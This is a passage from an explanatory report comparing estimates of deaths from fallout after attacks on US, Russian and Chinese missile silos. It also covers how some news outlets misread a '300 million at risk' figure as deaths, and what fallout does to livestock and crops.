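| Weather | Typical winds in four months | Recorded weather on 365 days |
| Shelter | Half at PF 3, half at PF 10 | Depends on population density and building height |
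| LD50 | 250, 350 or 450 rads | About 400 rads |
| Radiation counted towards early deaths | Peak unrepaired damage | Four days' dose |
| Late cancers | Included | Left out |
| Deaths | 2.4–15.0 million | 0.34–4.6 million, average 1.4 million |

The amount of fallout is probably the largest difference. If a low airburst makes half as much local fallout as a surface burst, the 1986 attack makes as much as 837 megatons exploded at the surface, or 2.3 times the 360 megatons in Philippe's simulations.

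Fallout would also start from fewer places, because three of the six Minuteman fields of 1986 have since closed, including Whiteman, which was upwind of Illinois. Population growth, however, would raise the estimated deaths. Daugherty and colleagues used the 1980 census, which counted about 227 million Americans, and by 2020 there were about 331 million.

Cancer and the LD50 explain much of the rest. Without cancers and with an LD50 of 450 rads, the 1986 estimate for February is 4.9 million deaths. Dividing that by 2.3, to allow crudely for the smaller fallout, gives about 2.1 million. That is well within Philippe's range and not far above his average for the whole year, which the summer days lower. Both studies also found far more deaths in winter than in summer.

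The four-day limit matters less than one might expect. If fallout arrives ten hours after the explosion, as in the worked example, a person outdoors would receive about 4,500 rem by the end of the fourth day, compared with about 4,700 under the 1986 method, which follows the dose for longer but allows for healing. Where fallout arrives after a full day, the four-day dose is about a fifth lower than the 1986 method's, so Philippe's method probably misses some deaths far downwind. His shelter assumptions could push the estimate either way, because he assumes people in cities are better protected than people in the countryside.

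Philippe's estimate and the older one describe different attacks, so both could be about right. If the United States still had a thousand silos, Philippe's method would give a higher toll. His estimate is the better guide to an attack today because it uses the present silos and real weather. Its main weakness is the choice of weapon, since two 800-kiloton surface bursts on each silo would double the fallout and smaller warheads would reduce it.

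The two studies are not completely independent. Von Hippel, who worked on the first, commented on Philippe and Stepanov's manuscript. But the newer study uses a different fallout program and different weather data, so its rough agreement with the 1986 estimate is stronger evidence than the agreement between the Princeton and Pentagon estimates.

In its press release for the 2023 article, *Devastating potential impact on US population* (2023), Scientific American wrote that earlier research "has underestimated the risk", referring to how many communities fallout might reach. Nature World News instead reported that earlier studies had underestimated the number of deaths, but Philippe's average is below the entire 1986 range for silos and a quarter of the Pentagon's 5.6 million.

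### How 300 million people "at risk" became 300 million deaths

The figure of 300 million comes from Philippe's article. He wrote that because winds vary so much, everyone in the contiguous United States would be "at risk of lethal fallout", as would people in the most populated parts of Canada and in northern Mexico, for a total of more than 300 million people.

No single attack in Philippe's simulations puts all of them in danger. His map combines the results for all 365 days and shows the highest dose each place received on any of them. Denver's worst day might be in April and Chicago's in December. The map shows both doses together, although the wind cannot blow the fallout in every direction at once. Scientific American explains this beside the map and adds that for most North Americans, the chance of an outdoor dose above 1 gray is about 1 percent.

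A 1 percent chance means three or four days in the year. An attack on a typical day would therefore expose roughly 3 million people, or 1 percent of 300 million, to more than 1 gray outdoors, plus some of those who live closer to the silos and face higher odds. That is a very large number, but about a hundredth of the number in the headlines.

The word "lethal" adds to the confusion. The press release defines lethal fallout as a dose of at least 1 gray, which is 1,000 times the annual limit for the public. Some people would die at that dose, but it takes about 4 gray to kill half of those exposed. The 1 gray threshold is also for a dose received outdoors. People who stayed in a house with a protection factor of 3 would receive a third of a gray, which would raise their risk of cancer but kill hardly any of them in the short term.

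Another of Philippe's maps is easy to misread for a similar reason. It shows the average dose at each place over all 365 simulated attacks, and most people in Montana, North Dakota, South Dakota, Nebraska and Minnesota live where that average is above 1 gray. The dose from any single attack could be far from the average. For example, a town would average 1 gray if it received 4 grays on one day in four and nothing on the others, but an attack on one of the bad days could kill half of the people outdoors.

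The press release reported that one to two million people would probably die and that "an estimated further 300 million" would be at risk. A hurried reader could easily add the two numbers together. The blog gaganadi (2023) said that "More than 300 million people would die from radiation" and included the one to two million deaths in that total. Nature World News wrote that fallout might kill over 300 million people "in the United States alone", although Philippe's figure includes Canadians and Mexicans.

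The most striking version of the claim was a Newsweek headline, "Nuclear Attack Worst-Case Scenario Would See 90% of Americans Wiped Out". *Nuclear attack on U.S. could kill 90% of Americans*, a post by Friedemann on an energy blog, reproduces the story. The text under the headline gives the correct range of 340,000 to 4.6 million deaths and describes the 300 million as people at risk. It also reports that on 2 December, the worst day of the year, a fatal dose would have reached Chicago and Washington. Even then, the 4.6 million deaths would be about 1.4 percent of the US population.

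Neither Newsweek nor Nature World News explains where the 90 percent comes from. Most likely, somebody divided 300 million by the population of the United States, which was about 332 million in 2021. The result is meaningless even as a measure of risk, because the 300 million was a loose total for parts of three countries and, according to Philippe's article, everyone in the contiguous United States was at risk.

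New fallout maps have kept the subject in the news. *The Nuclear Sponge* (Winkie, Padilla and colleagues, 2026), published in USA Today, maps what could happen if an enemy attacked the silos. Google Maps Mania's *Fallout* (2026) presented these maps as a guide to surviving "a full-scale nuclear attack", which is a different and much deadlier event. Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) was more careful when it reprinted one of Philippe's maps in February, with a caption describing areas "at risk" of high levels of fallout, based on simulations for each day of 2021.

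### The other "90 percent"

People also use the 90 percent figure for a different kind of attack, an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack, in which a nuclear weapon explodes high above a country and disables its power grid. They claim that nine out of ten Americans could die within a year, mostly because food, water and medicine would run out.

The 90 percent claim became widely known after a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2008. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described a forthcoming novel in which 90 percent of Americans die in the year after an EMP attack. He asked William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on the threat, whether that was realistic, and Graham agreed it was in the right range. Graham reasoned that without modern infrastructure the country might support about 30 million people in a rural economy, a tenth of its 2008 population. He based this on a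 comparison with the past and did not calculate how many people would die.

Readers who have seen both claims may find each more believable, but the 2023 news stories do not seem to have drawn on the older one. Newsweek and Nature World News wrote about fallout and did not mention an electromagnetic pulse. Philippe did not simulate damage to the power grid either. A pulse that covered the whole country would require an explosion far above the lower atmosphere, which a silo-only attack does not include.

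## How many people would die if Russian or Chinese silos were attacked?

The figures so far are for American deaths, but American war plans have long included strikes on other countries' silos. Philippe and Stepanov estimate that an attack on China's new missile fields would kill an average of about 4.6 million people, more than three times Philippe's average for an attack on American silos. In 2001 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, ran a detailed simulation of strikes on Russia's silos. *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces* gives 0.8 to 3.8 million deaths if people sheltered for two days, and 3.2 to 17.6 million if nobody did. Russia has since given up more than half of those silos.

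### Soviet deaths in the official studies

The government calculations collected in *The Effects of Nuclear War* put Soviet deaths within 30 days of an attack on silos alone at between less than 1 percent and 4 percent of the population. The Soviet Union had about 260 million people, so 4 percent would be a little over 10 million. Each attack used one warhead per silo:

- Less than 1 percent: a low airburst of 40 kilotons, 200 kilotons or one megaton
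- 1 percent: a 200-kiloton surface burst
- 4 percent: a one-megaton surface burst

Estimates of American deaths ranged from 1 to 10 percent of the population, but Soviet citizens would not have been safer under the same attack. The heaviest attack modeled on the United States used six megatons per silo, compared with one megaton per silo for the Soviet Union.

The Soviet figures were also lower because all but one of the studies assumed that the Soviet Union struck first and the United States retaliated. The Soviet strike would destroy some American missiles, leaving fewer to fire back. Soviet leaders planning a war could also move people into shelters beforehand, which they could not do before a surprise American attack. Assuming a Soviet first strike was probably natural for American officials, who wanted to know whether their forces could survive one and respond.

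For an American attack on all Soviet nuclear forces, the US arms control agency, ACDA, estimated that less than 1 percent of the Soviet population would die, while the Pentagon estimated up to 5 percent. ACDA allowed for the American missiles that a Soviet first strike would destroy, and the Pentagon did not. This explains only part of the gap, and it is hard to say how much, because the Pentagon also assumed poorer shelter and used more detailed population data.

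*The Effects of Nuclear War* also cites an unpublished ACDA analysis with higher figures for an attack on silos alone. ACDA estimated that 3.7 to 13.5 million people would die if 90 percent of city dwellers had shelter, and 6.0 to 27.7 million if only 10 percent did. It gave rural people a protection factor of 6 in both cases, so the extra deaths, up to 14 million, would all be from fallout in cities.

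Even with good shelter, ACDA's highest figure is about 5 percent of the Soviet population, above the range in the other studies. ACDA may have assumed a heavier attack. Its analysis may also be the one in which the United States struck first, but OTA did not say which study that was.

The Soviet government had made more preparations for sheltering people than the American government. But many people would have had to improvise shelters, and OTA pointed out that frozen ground or mud would make that difficult at some times of year.

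### The Princeton group's estimate for both countries

In a 1988 Scientific American article, von Hippel, Daugherty and colleagues used the same method to estimate both countries' losses. They calculated that an American attack on Soviet nuclear forces would kill 15 to 32 million people, and that a Soviet attack on American forces would kill 12 to 27 million. One to eight million of the survivors would later die of cancer. As in their 1986 study, the ranges reflect different assumptions about city fires and the LD50.

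The American attack would use slightly more than 4,000 warheads against 1,740 targets, with a total yield of about 800 megatons. The Soviet attack would use about 1,300 megatons. The American attack would kill as many people with less explosive power, partly because much of the fallout would land on the crowded European part of the Soviet Union. Lethal fallout would cover a larger share of the United States, but fewer people lived in the areas it would cover.

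All but about 100 of the Soviet targets were silos and their launch centres. The rest accounted for a large share of the deaths because they included command bunkers around Moscow, the headquarters of the Baltic fleet in Leningrad and the port of Vladivostok. The researchers found that blast and fire would kill roughly as many people as fallout. Blast and fire kill few people around silos, so attacks on silos probably accounted for no more than about half of the 15 to 32 million deaths. They also found that, with one exception, an attack on any single class of target in either country would kill at least a million people.

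As in 1986, the researchers warned of further deaths from exposure, famine and disease without calculating them. They thought tens of millions more people might die if either country's economy and society collapsed, but they were describing the aftermath of a much wider attack than one on silos.

### The 2001 simulation of an attack on Russia

NRDC simulated an American attack on every part of Russia's nuclear forces, including mobile missiles, submarine and bomber bases, warhead stores, weapon factories and communications. The simulated attack used 1,289 warheads and killed 8 to 12 million people. The silos were the largest group of targets and received 720 of the warheads, with a combined yield of about 250 megatons.

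Russia then had 360 working silos in six fields, stretching from just west of Moscow to Siberia. American planners believed that the hardest silos could withstand blast pressures above 10,000 pounds per square inch. A 300-kiloton warhead would have to explode within about 140 metres of such a silo to destroy it. The most accurate American missile had about a 73 percent chance of doing so with one warhead and 92 percent with two.

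NRDC therefore assigned two warheads to each silo and set them all to explode on the ground. A burst up to about 200 metres high would have been nearly as effective, but the analysts thought the error in the height of the explosion was probably about that large, and a warhead that exploded much higher would fail to destroy the silo. They estimated that the attack would destroy all but 24 of the silos, and that another 360 warheads would destroy only seven more.

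They simulated the attack for each month of the year with three wind patterns, four kinds of shelter and two fission fractions (50 and 80 percent). If people stayed in houses or apartment buildings for at least two days, 0.8 to 3.8 million would die, compared with 3.2 to 17.6 million if everyone stayed outdoors. Few people would stay outside for two days, so the second range is useful mainly for showing how many live where the fallout would land.

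An attack on Kozelsk, the silo field nearest Moscow, produces the highest estimates. In June the wind most often blows from there towards the capital. If fission supplied 80 percent of the explosive power and nobody took shelter, fallout from Kozelsk would kill 13.3 million people, although the field would receive only about a seventh of the explosive power used on the silos. The attacks on Kozelsk and on Tatishchevo, near the Volga, would cause about ten times as many casualties as the attacks on the Siberian fields.

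Sheltering in ordinary houses would save most people in Moscow, because the area of lethal radiation would then end just outside the city. Many Muscovites would still fall ill, which is probably why the highest estimates for sheltered people are 15.1 million casualties but only 3.8 million deaths.

The figures for sheltered people are probably somewhat low, because NRDC added up the dose over only two days. Where fallout arrives after ten hours, a person receives only a little more than half of the two-week dose by the end of the two days. People who left shelter on the third day and stayed in the area would keep absorbing radiation.

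Some of the deaths would be outside the country attacked. Fallout from a February attack on two missile fields near the border with Kazakhstan could kill 745,000 unsheltered people there.

Fallout from different targets can land in the same place, so a person who would survive the dose from the silos alone might die from the combined dose. Subtracting the silo deaths from the 8 to 12 million therefore doesn't give the number of deaths caused by the other targets alone.

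### Russia's silos today

Russia has about 150 silos in four fields. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists 60 single-warhead missiles in silos at Tatishchevo and up to 46 silos for heavy missiles at Dombarovsky and Uzhur. Kozelsk has about 30 more, and another 12 at Dombarovsky hold missiles with the Avangard glide vehicle, a manoeuvring warhead. Most of Russia's estimated 324 ICBMs are now on mobile launchers, which a silo-only attack would not target.

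The older totals are based on a missile force that no longer exists. The official studies of the 1970s covered about 1,400 silos, some of them in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and their percentages are of the whole Soviet population. The attack in the 1988 study targeted more than 1,600 silos and launch centres. The 2001 simulation is closer to today's force, but two of the six missile fields it covered have since closed.

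Those two, Aleysk and Kartaly, were among the less dangerous for civilians. Kozelsk and Tatishchevo are more dangerous, and both remain in use with about half as many silos as in 2001. Halving the estimates for the silo attack would give roughly 0.4 to 1.9 million deaths with shelter and 1.6 to 8.8 million without. This is only a rough guide, because half as much fallout halves the dose, but deaths could fall by more or less than half, depending on how many people were close to the lethal dose before.

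Russia is also preparing to replace its oldest silo missiles with the heavy Sarmat, after years of delays and failed tests. A satellite photograph taken in June 2026 shows preparations to load one into a silo near Uzhur, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Combat Deployment of RS-28 Sarmat Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (2026). The International Institute for Strategic Studies thinks Russia may be getting the missile ready for combat duty, according to Murdoch's *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated test failures* (2026). Sarmat will go into existing silos, so it should not add targets. But each missile can probably carry up to ten warheads, which would make its silo a more attractive target.

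### China's new silo fields

China had few silos until about 2020, when it began building three large fields in its northern deserts. Philippe and Stepanov simulated an attack on the 270 silos that analysts had found by January 2022: 120 at Yumen, 82 at Ordos and 68 at Hami. They ran one simulation for each day of 2021, with two 300-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level on each silo.

If people in China sheltered where they were, an average of 4.6 million would die, and 13.9 million on the worst day. With no shelter, the average would be 17.9 million and the maximum 46.6 million. These figures include only deaths from radiation sickness.

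The attack totals 162 megatons, less than half the 360 megatons in Philippe's simulations for the United States, but its average death toll is more than three times as high. A small part of the difference arises because the Chinese study adds up the radiation dose over a longer period. Most of it is probably due to the larger number of people downwind.

Ordos has 30 percent of the silos in the three fields but accounts for 70 percent of the deaths, or about 39,000 per silo, compared with about 7,000 at the other two. It is some 430 miles west of Beijing, and the jet stream usually carries its fallout east. Yumen and Hami are much farther west, so more of their fallout lands in thinly populated areas and the rest has longer to decay.

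The danger to Beijing is greatest in winter, when the winds over Ordos typically blow straight towards it. In the simulation for 15 December, 25 million people are in the path of potentially lethal fallout and 9 million die even though they shelter. Philippe and Stepanov estimate that about half of Beijing's 21 million people could die if the wind blew in that direction during an attack.

In a different wind, the fallout would endanger other cities instead of Beijing. The wind blew towards the southeast for a time in late April 2021. An attack then could have exposed people outdoors in Taiyuan and Zhengzhou to more than 10 grays (1,000 rads), and those outdoors in Jinan, Nanjing and even Shanghai to between 1 and 5 grays.

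Neighbouring countries would usually have far fewer deaths, with averages of about 7,000 in North Korea, 6,000 in South Korea and fewer than 2,000 in Japan. But on the worst day for each country, the toll would be about 427,000 in North Korea, 230,000 in South Korea and 178,000 in Japan, even if none of them were at war.

The choice of warhead could change all of these figures. Philippe and Stepanov calculate that other plausible American weapons would release 0.3 to 2.4 times as much radioactivity.

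China has continued to build silos. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, counts some 320 in the three fields, about 50 more than in the simulation. The extra silos would add far more deaths if they are at Ordos than if they are at Hami. China is also building new silos outside these fields for its older liquid-fuelled missiles, according to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists report quoted by the EurAsian Times.

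Many of the new silos may be empty. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reported that US intelligence believes about a third of them hold missiles. The Federation of American Scientists, which monitors the fields by satellite, has not found enough evidence to confirm the Pentagon's estimate of more than 100 loaded silos. An American planner who could not tell which silos were loaded would probably have to attack them all. That would take about 640 warheads to destroy perhaps 100 missiles, and attacking an empty silo would produce as much fallout as attacking a loaded one.

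Philippe and Stepanov question the wisdom of building large silo fields upwind of dense populations. But Zhang argues that the main motive for China's build-up has been fear of losing a small force to an American first strike. More silos make such a strike harder and so perhaps less likely, but more Chinese civilians would die if it happened. Americans have had the same argument about their own silos since the 1970s.

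### Adding up the two sides

The table gives the main estimates for attacks on the Soviet Union, Russia and China.

| Estimate | Attack | Deaths with shelter | Deaths with little or no shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silos alone** | | | |
| *The Effects of Nuclear War*, Soviet Union | One warhead per silo | Under 1% to 4% (up to about 10 million) | – |
| ACDA, Soviet Union | Varied | 3.7–13.5 million | 6.0–27.7 million |
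| NRDC, Russia | 720 warheads on 360 silos | 0.8–3.8 million | 3.2–17.6 million |
| Philippe and Stepanov, China | 540 warheads on 270 silos | Average 4.6 million, maximum 13.9 million | Average 17.9 million, maximum 46.6 million |
| **All nuclear forces** | | | |
| Scientific American, Soviet Union | About 4,000 warheads on 1,740 targets | 15–32 million | – |
| NRDC, Russia | 1,289 warheads | 8–12 million | – |

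The 1988 study's estimates for the two countries are the easiest to add because the researchers used the same assumptions for both. They total 27 to 59 million deaths from attacks on all nuclear forces. They don't support any total for attacks on silos alone, and both arsenals have shrunk a great deal since then.

Adding averages is a reasonable way to estimate deaths from attacks on silos today. Philippe's average of 1.4 million American deaths and the average of 4.6 million deaths in China add up to about 6 million. This sum mixes four-day and two-week radiation doses. It also assumes that China would use most of its roughly 600 warheads on American silos, and that they would be as powerful as the 800-kiloton weapons in Philippe's simulations. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) thinks China's newer long-range warheads mostly have yields of several hundred kilotons, so the American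 part may be too high. For the United States and Russia, adding Philippe's average to the halved NRDC range gives about 2 to 3 million deaths with shelter, but the Russian part is much less certain.

The worst cases are harder to combine. Philippe's deadliest day for Americans is in December, while NRDC found the most casualties in Russia in June, so adding the two maximums would mix the weather of two seasons. In an exchange with China, the same winter day could be bad for both sides, but showing this would require a joint simulation.

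It would also be wrong to add a figure for silos in one country to a figure for all nuclear forces in the other. Adding Philippe's 1.4 million for silos to the 8 to 12 million for all of Russia's nuclear forces would make an exchange of strikes on silos look several times deadlier than the evidence supports.

The second country to strike would have little reason to aim at silos. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 892 warheads deployed on land-based missiles, including mobile ones, and an attack on the American silos would use almost exactly that many. Unless Russia used submarine missiles instead, an American reply against Russian silos would hit mostly empty ones. A president who wanted to retaliate would probably choose other targets, many of them in or near cities.

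Neither government could be sure that the other would recognize a limited attack. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then the top American military officer, told President Kennedy in the early 1960s that Soviet leaders might not be able to tell an attack on military targets from an all-out one. He said that limiting the attack had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure" because of the fallout and the number of targets near cities. He was talking about a much longer target list than the silos, but a Chinese leader would find it just as hard to recognize an attack as limited if it killed nine million people around Beijing.

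## What would fallout do to livestock, crops and farm work?

Most American silos stand among pastures and grain fields, so the fallout that endangers people would also land on farms. Grazing cattle would suffer most because they swallow fallout with the grass, so they could die from a dose of gamma rays that cattle in a barn would probably survive. Crops tolerate much larger doses, but crop losses would depend on the month of the attack. Farmers might also have to stay out of undamaged fields until it was too late to plant or harvest them.

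### Three kinds of injury

Gamma rays from fallout on the ground pass through an animal's whole body and damage its bone marrow, much as they do in people. *The Effects of Nuclear War* gives the doses that would kill half the animals in a barn: 400 roentgens for sheep, 500 for cattle, 600 for pigs and 850 for poultry.

Experiments support the figure for cattle. *Lethal Dose Studies with Cattle Exposed to Whole-Body Co60 Gamma Radiation* reports on 60 adult Herefords given doses between 450 and 700 roentgens. It calculated that 543 roentgens would kill half of such cattle within 30 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 518 to 567. The cattle that died lived for about 20 days on average after exposure, and all of those had damaged marrow and infections.

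Beta rays from fallout on an animal's back can burn the skin, as happened to cattle near Alamogordo, New Mexico, after the first atomic test in July 1945. *Vulnerability of Food Crop and Livestock Production to Fallout Radiation* (Bell and Cole, 1967) cites estimates that the cattle received 37,000 rads to the skin and 150 rads to the whole body. The burns left scars but made little difference to the animals' productive lives. Such burns require many particles close together. According to Mikhail's *Beta-Radiation Doses from Fallout Particles Deposited on the Skin*, a single particle up to half a millimetre across would not cause an ulcer even if it landed 17 minutes after the explosion.

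Swallowed fallout is more dangerous to cattle and sheep because their stomachs trap heavy particles. The particles sink into pockets in the first of the four chambers, the rumen, and the last, the abomasum, and stay there while the feed moves on. Beta rays from the particles then burn the stomach wall next to them.

Early studies missed this effect because researchers fed dogs and goats dissolved radioactive material, which travels through the gut with the food. They concluded that the large intestine would suffer most. A 1963 National Academy of Sciences report also assumed that pasture plants would hold only 1 percent of the fallout that landed on them. In later trials in Colorado with radioactive sand, the plants held between 5 and 25 percent.

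### Feeding simulated fallout to sheep and steers

In the late 1960s a laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tested all three kinds of injury on animals for the government's Office of Civil Defense. *Fallout Radiation Effects on Livestock (Part A) and Food Crops (Part B)*, by Bell, Sasser and colleagues, describes the work on sheep. The team reported its cattle results at a 1970 symposium, before it had finished observing the survivors. Bensen and Sparrow edited the symposium papers, which were published in 1971 as *Survival of food crops and livestock in the event of nuclear war*.

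The researchers divided 64 young sheep into eight groups of eight, and later did the same with 64 young Hereford steers. One group of each species was a control. The others received one, two or all three of these treatments:

- **Gamma rays:** 240 roentgens to the whole body, over four hours
- **Skin burns:** 57,000 rads of beta rays to the back, covering 12 percent of a sheep's skin or 8 percent of a steer's
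- **Swallowed fallout:** sand coated with radioactive yttrium, mixed into the feed for three days

They chose the amount of sand to match grazing on a pasture that had kept 7 percent of its fallout for the sheep and 9 percent for the steers. The table shows how many of the eight animals in each group died within about 60 days.

| Treatment | Sheep | Steers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Gamma rays | 0 | 0 |
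| Skin burns | 1 (accidental) | 0 |
| Swallowed fallout | 1 | 2 |
| Gamma rays and skin burns | 0 | 0 |
| Swallowed fallout and skin burns | 0 | 2 |
| Swallowed fallout and gamma rays | 3 | 5 |
| All three | 4 | 8 |

The gamma dose alone killed no animals in that time. When the researchers combined it with the other two treatments, half of the sheep and all of the steers died.

The steers that swallowed the sand developed diarrhoea, and after nine days they were eating less than 5 percent of the normal amount of feed. Within five weeks they had lost a quarter of their weight. Healthy steers given equally small rations lost only 9 percent, so hunger explains only part of the weight loss. Post-mortem examinations showed large areas of dead tissue in the rumen and abomasum.

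From these results, Bell, Sasser and West made what they called "very rough estimates" of the gamma dose that would kill half of the animals in different surroundings. The figures are in roentgens:

| Animal | In a barn | In an open pen | On pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 500 | 450 | 180 |
| Sheep | 400 | 350 | 240 |
| Horses | 670 | 600 | 350 |
| Pigs | 640 | 600 | 550 |
| Poultry | 900 | 850 | 800 |

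Fallout lands on the backs of animals in pens and on pasture, but only those on pasture eat much of it. For pigs, horses and poultry, the last two columns are guesses based on anatomy and feeding habits. The figures for pigs and poultry in *The Effects of Nuclear War* match the middle column here, although OTA applied them to animals in barns, a difference too small to matter.

The 180-roentgen figure for grazing cattle matters most and is among the least certain. The team tested only one gamma dose and one amount of sand, and all eight steers died. The dose that would kill half of such cattle is therefore probably below 240 roentgens, but the experiment doesn't show how far below.

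The skin treatment may also have been too harsh. The researchers had based it on the Alamogordo cattle, whose skin received about 240 times as much radiation as their bodies. Later measurements on plants near an underground test that leaked found a ratio of only 12 to 1. Adding skin burns to the other two treatments raised the number of dead steers from five to eight, so a lower skin dose might have left some survivors. But even without skin burns, swallowed fallout and a normally harmless gamma dose killed three of eight sheep and five of eight steers. A 1985 review, *Radiation effects on livestock*, also concluded that cattle are more sensitive to swallowed fallout than other farm animals.

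Many surviving animals would produce less meat and milk. The four sheep that lived through all three treatments gained 7 kilograms in 40 weeks, while the untreated sheep gained 24. The team expected a large drop in productivity among grazing cattle and sheep wherever the gamma dose was above 100 roentgens. Gamma rays alone do much less lasting harm. The laboratory followed 179 beef cows that had survived a large gamma dose, and they bred normally for eight years.

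### Bringing the animals in

Keeping animals from grazing for the first few days would save more of them than anything else a farmer could do. The sand experiments suggest that cattle would be better off with no feed at all than on a heavily contaminated pasture. Farm animals can live for many days without feed but only a few days without water, so a farmer who shut them in a barn would still have to get water to them. Cattle crowded together in a pen would shield each other from some of the gamma rays. A Soviet civil defence textbook suggested covering large animals with canvas or blankets and fitting them with muzzle bags.

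An ordinary barn has a protection factor of only about 2, but it also keeps fallout off the animals and stops them eating contaminated grass. Bell, Sasser and West thought that cattle in barns could survive ten times as much outdoor radiation as cattle on pasture, but their own estimates imply only between five and six times as much. They estimated that 180 roentgens would kill half of the cattle on pasture and 500 would kill half of those in a barn, which corresponds to an outdoor dose of about 1,000.

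Barns would therefore make the most difference where the outdoor dose was between about 200 and 1,000 roentgens. Closer to the silos, they would not be enough. In the earlier worked example, the two-week outdoor dose was about 3,000 rem after allowing for rough ground and newer dose rates. Cattle in a barn would receive about 1,500 rem, and almost all would die.

Farmers could probably look after their animals in places where barns would keep the animals alive. If the outdoor dose over two weeks was 600 rem, for example, the dose rate two days after the explosion would be about 4 rem per hour. A farmer who spent an hour a day outdoors from then until the end of the second week would receive about 15 rem, far too little to cause radiation sickness. In the more contaminated place, the farmer would receive about 20 rem in the first hour alone. But without a radiation meter, farmers would not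 know which of these places they were in.

Most cattle would also be outdoors when the attack came. Of the 112 million cattle in the United States in 1970, Bell, Sasser and West estimated that 89 million were on pasture. They calculated what farmers could do with four hours of warning:

| Where the cattle would be | No warning | After four hours |
|---|---|---|
| In barns or other shelter | About 5 million | 31 million |
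| In pens | 18 million | 43 million |
| On pasture | 89 million | 38 million |

The team was estimating only what farmers might manage in four hours, and did not expect them to neglect other emergency tasks to do it. The estimate also covers the whole country. The team thought trying to gather herds on large ranges that quickly would be futile, and such ranches are common around the silos in Montana and Wyoming. Small farms, such as those in Tennessee, could do much better. Winter would help in the north because many herds would already be eating stored hay, although fallout could still land on feed left in the open.

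### How much radiation crops can stand

Crops have no bone marrow to lose, and most can absorb a dose that would kill any farm animal. *The Effects of Nuclear War* lists the doses that would halve the yields of various crops:

| Crop | Dose that halves the yield (roentgens) |
|---|---|
| Peas | Less than 1,000 |
| Rye | 1,000–2,000 |
| Wheat, maize (corn), cucumbers | 2,000–4,000 |
| Cotton, melons | 6,000–8,000 |
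| Soybeans, beets | Up to 12,000 |
| Rice, strawberries | 12,000–16,000 |
| Squash | 16,000–24,000 |

By these figures, halving a wheat crop takes at least four times as much radiation as killing half of the people exposed, and more than ten times as much as killing half of the grazing cattle. Fallout would therefore kill livestock over a much larger area than it would ruin crops.

A single figure for each crop leaves out large differences between stages of growth. Killion and Constantin, who wrote the crop half of the Oak Ridge report, grew plants in halved oil drums and exposed them to gamma rays at different ages. Maize that received 2,500 roentgens between 14 and 48 days after the shoots appeared produced no grain. Older plants did better the closer they were to maturity. Wheat given 1,600 roentgens lost the most grain if it was forming its flowering heads at the time. In young rice,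 2,500 roentgens had no effect on grain yield.

Even smaller doses can harm young cereals. Bell and Cole describe experiments in which 1,000 rads cut wheat yields by more than half at the seedling stage but had no effect when the wheat was in bloom. In another experiment, 600 rads cut the barley harvest to 16 percent of normal. Varieties of the same crop can differ sixfold in their resistance to radiation. OTA's range for wheat is therefore probably too optimistic for young plants.

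Some of the laboratory results may overstate the damage to crops, because the researchers delivered the radiation quickly. Killion and Constantin gave their maize its whole dose in about an hour, while fallout would take days or weeks. Plants can repair some damage if they have time. One variety of barley died after 1,000 rads delivered in a day, but at 63 rads a day the lethal dose was 4,000 rads. The lethal dose from real fallout would be somewhere in between, because fallout delivers a large part of its radiation in the first day or two.

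Farmers might not see the damage at first. A plant that has received a lethal dose can stay green for weeks while its new growth fails. Some plants grow normal-looking leaves and stalks but no grain. By the time a farmer could tell that a field had failed, it might be too late to sow another crop. Cattle could perhaps eat the failed crop once the fallout had decayed.

### The uncertainty about beta rays

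Most experiments on crops used gamma rays, but fallout also clings to leaves and exposes them to beta rays at very close range. OTA says the beta dose to a plant could be 1 to 20 times the gamma dose. Bell and Cole give a beta dose about 4 times the gamma dose for growing tissue that is covered by two millimetres of plant and a metre from the contaminated surface, and more than 60 times for the surface of a leaf.

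The ratio of beta to gamma dose could greatly change the estimated losses. Suppose that a total dose of 3,000 rads halves a wheat crop and that beta and gamma radiation do equal harm per rad. If the two doses are equal, the crop reaches that total at a gamma dose of 1,500 rads. If the beta dose is 20 times as large, a gamma dose of about 140 rads is enough, which would make wheat about as vulnerable as grazing cattle.

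Other evidence suggests the higher ratio is too pessimistic for a whole season. In field trials at Oak Ridge and elsewhere, wind and rain removed at least 90 percent of the particles from plants within one or two weeks. Also, the tissue that matters most for the harvest is often inside the stem or, in young cereals, below the soil.

In *U.S. Agriculture*, a 1969 study for the Office of Civil Defense, Brown and Pilz tested how much the uncertainty mattered by trying a range of assumptions about how fallout lands and stays on plants. The total dose rarely changed by more than a factor of two. Halving the dose assumed to damage a crop changed the share that survived by less than 10 percent, probably because doses fall steeply towards the edge of a fallout pattern, so a crop twice as sensitive would die over an area only somewhat larger. The beta problem is therefore less worrying for national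 totals than for an individual field.

### The month of the attack

OTA's calendar combines the damage to plants with the time that farmers would have to stay out of their fields:

| Time of attack | Likely effect on contaminated farmland |
|---|---|
| October to January | Slight, because most of the radioactivity would decay before planting |
| February or March | Late planting, with lower yields or a switch to faster-growing crops |
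| April to June | Possible loss of the whole crop |
| July or August | Possibly slight, if the plants were mature enough to escape damage |
| Just before or during harvest | Possible loss of the whole crop, because farmers could not gather it |

Winter wheat follows a different calendar, because farmers across the Great Plains sow it in autumn. Young plants are therefore in the ground between October and January. In Killion and Constantin's experiment, wheat that received 1,600 roentgens during its first 85 days did not survive the winter. An autumn attack could therefore destroy winter wheat near the silos, though farmers might be able to sow a different crop in spring.

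Brown and Pilz calculated the losses month by month for the largest farming region in the country, which grows a great deal of wheat. They measured the surviving harvest in calories:

- Crops that people eat did worst after an attack in May, when 72 percent survived, and best in October, when 90 percent did.
- Animal feed did worst in September, at 83.5 percent, and best in October, at 92.5 percent.
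- Potatoes were the most vulnerable crop, with less than 40 percent surviving an attack in July.

These losses are much smaller than the "whole crop" in OTA's calendar because OTA was describing fields under heavy fallout, while Brown and Pilz averaged over a whole region, where many fields would receive little or none. Brown and Pilz expected an attack in June to destroy about twice as much of the country's harvest as one in late autumn.

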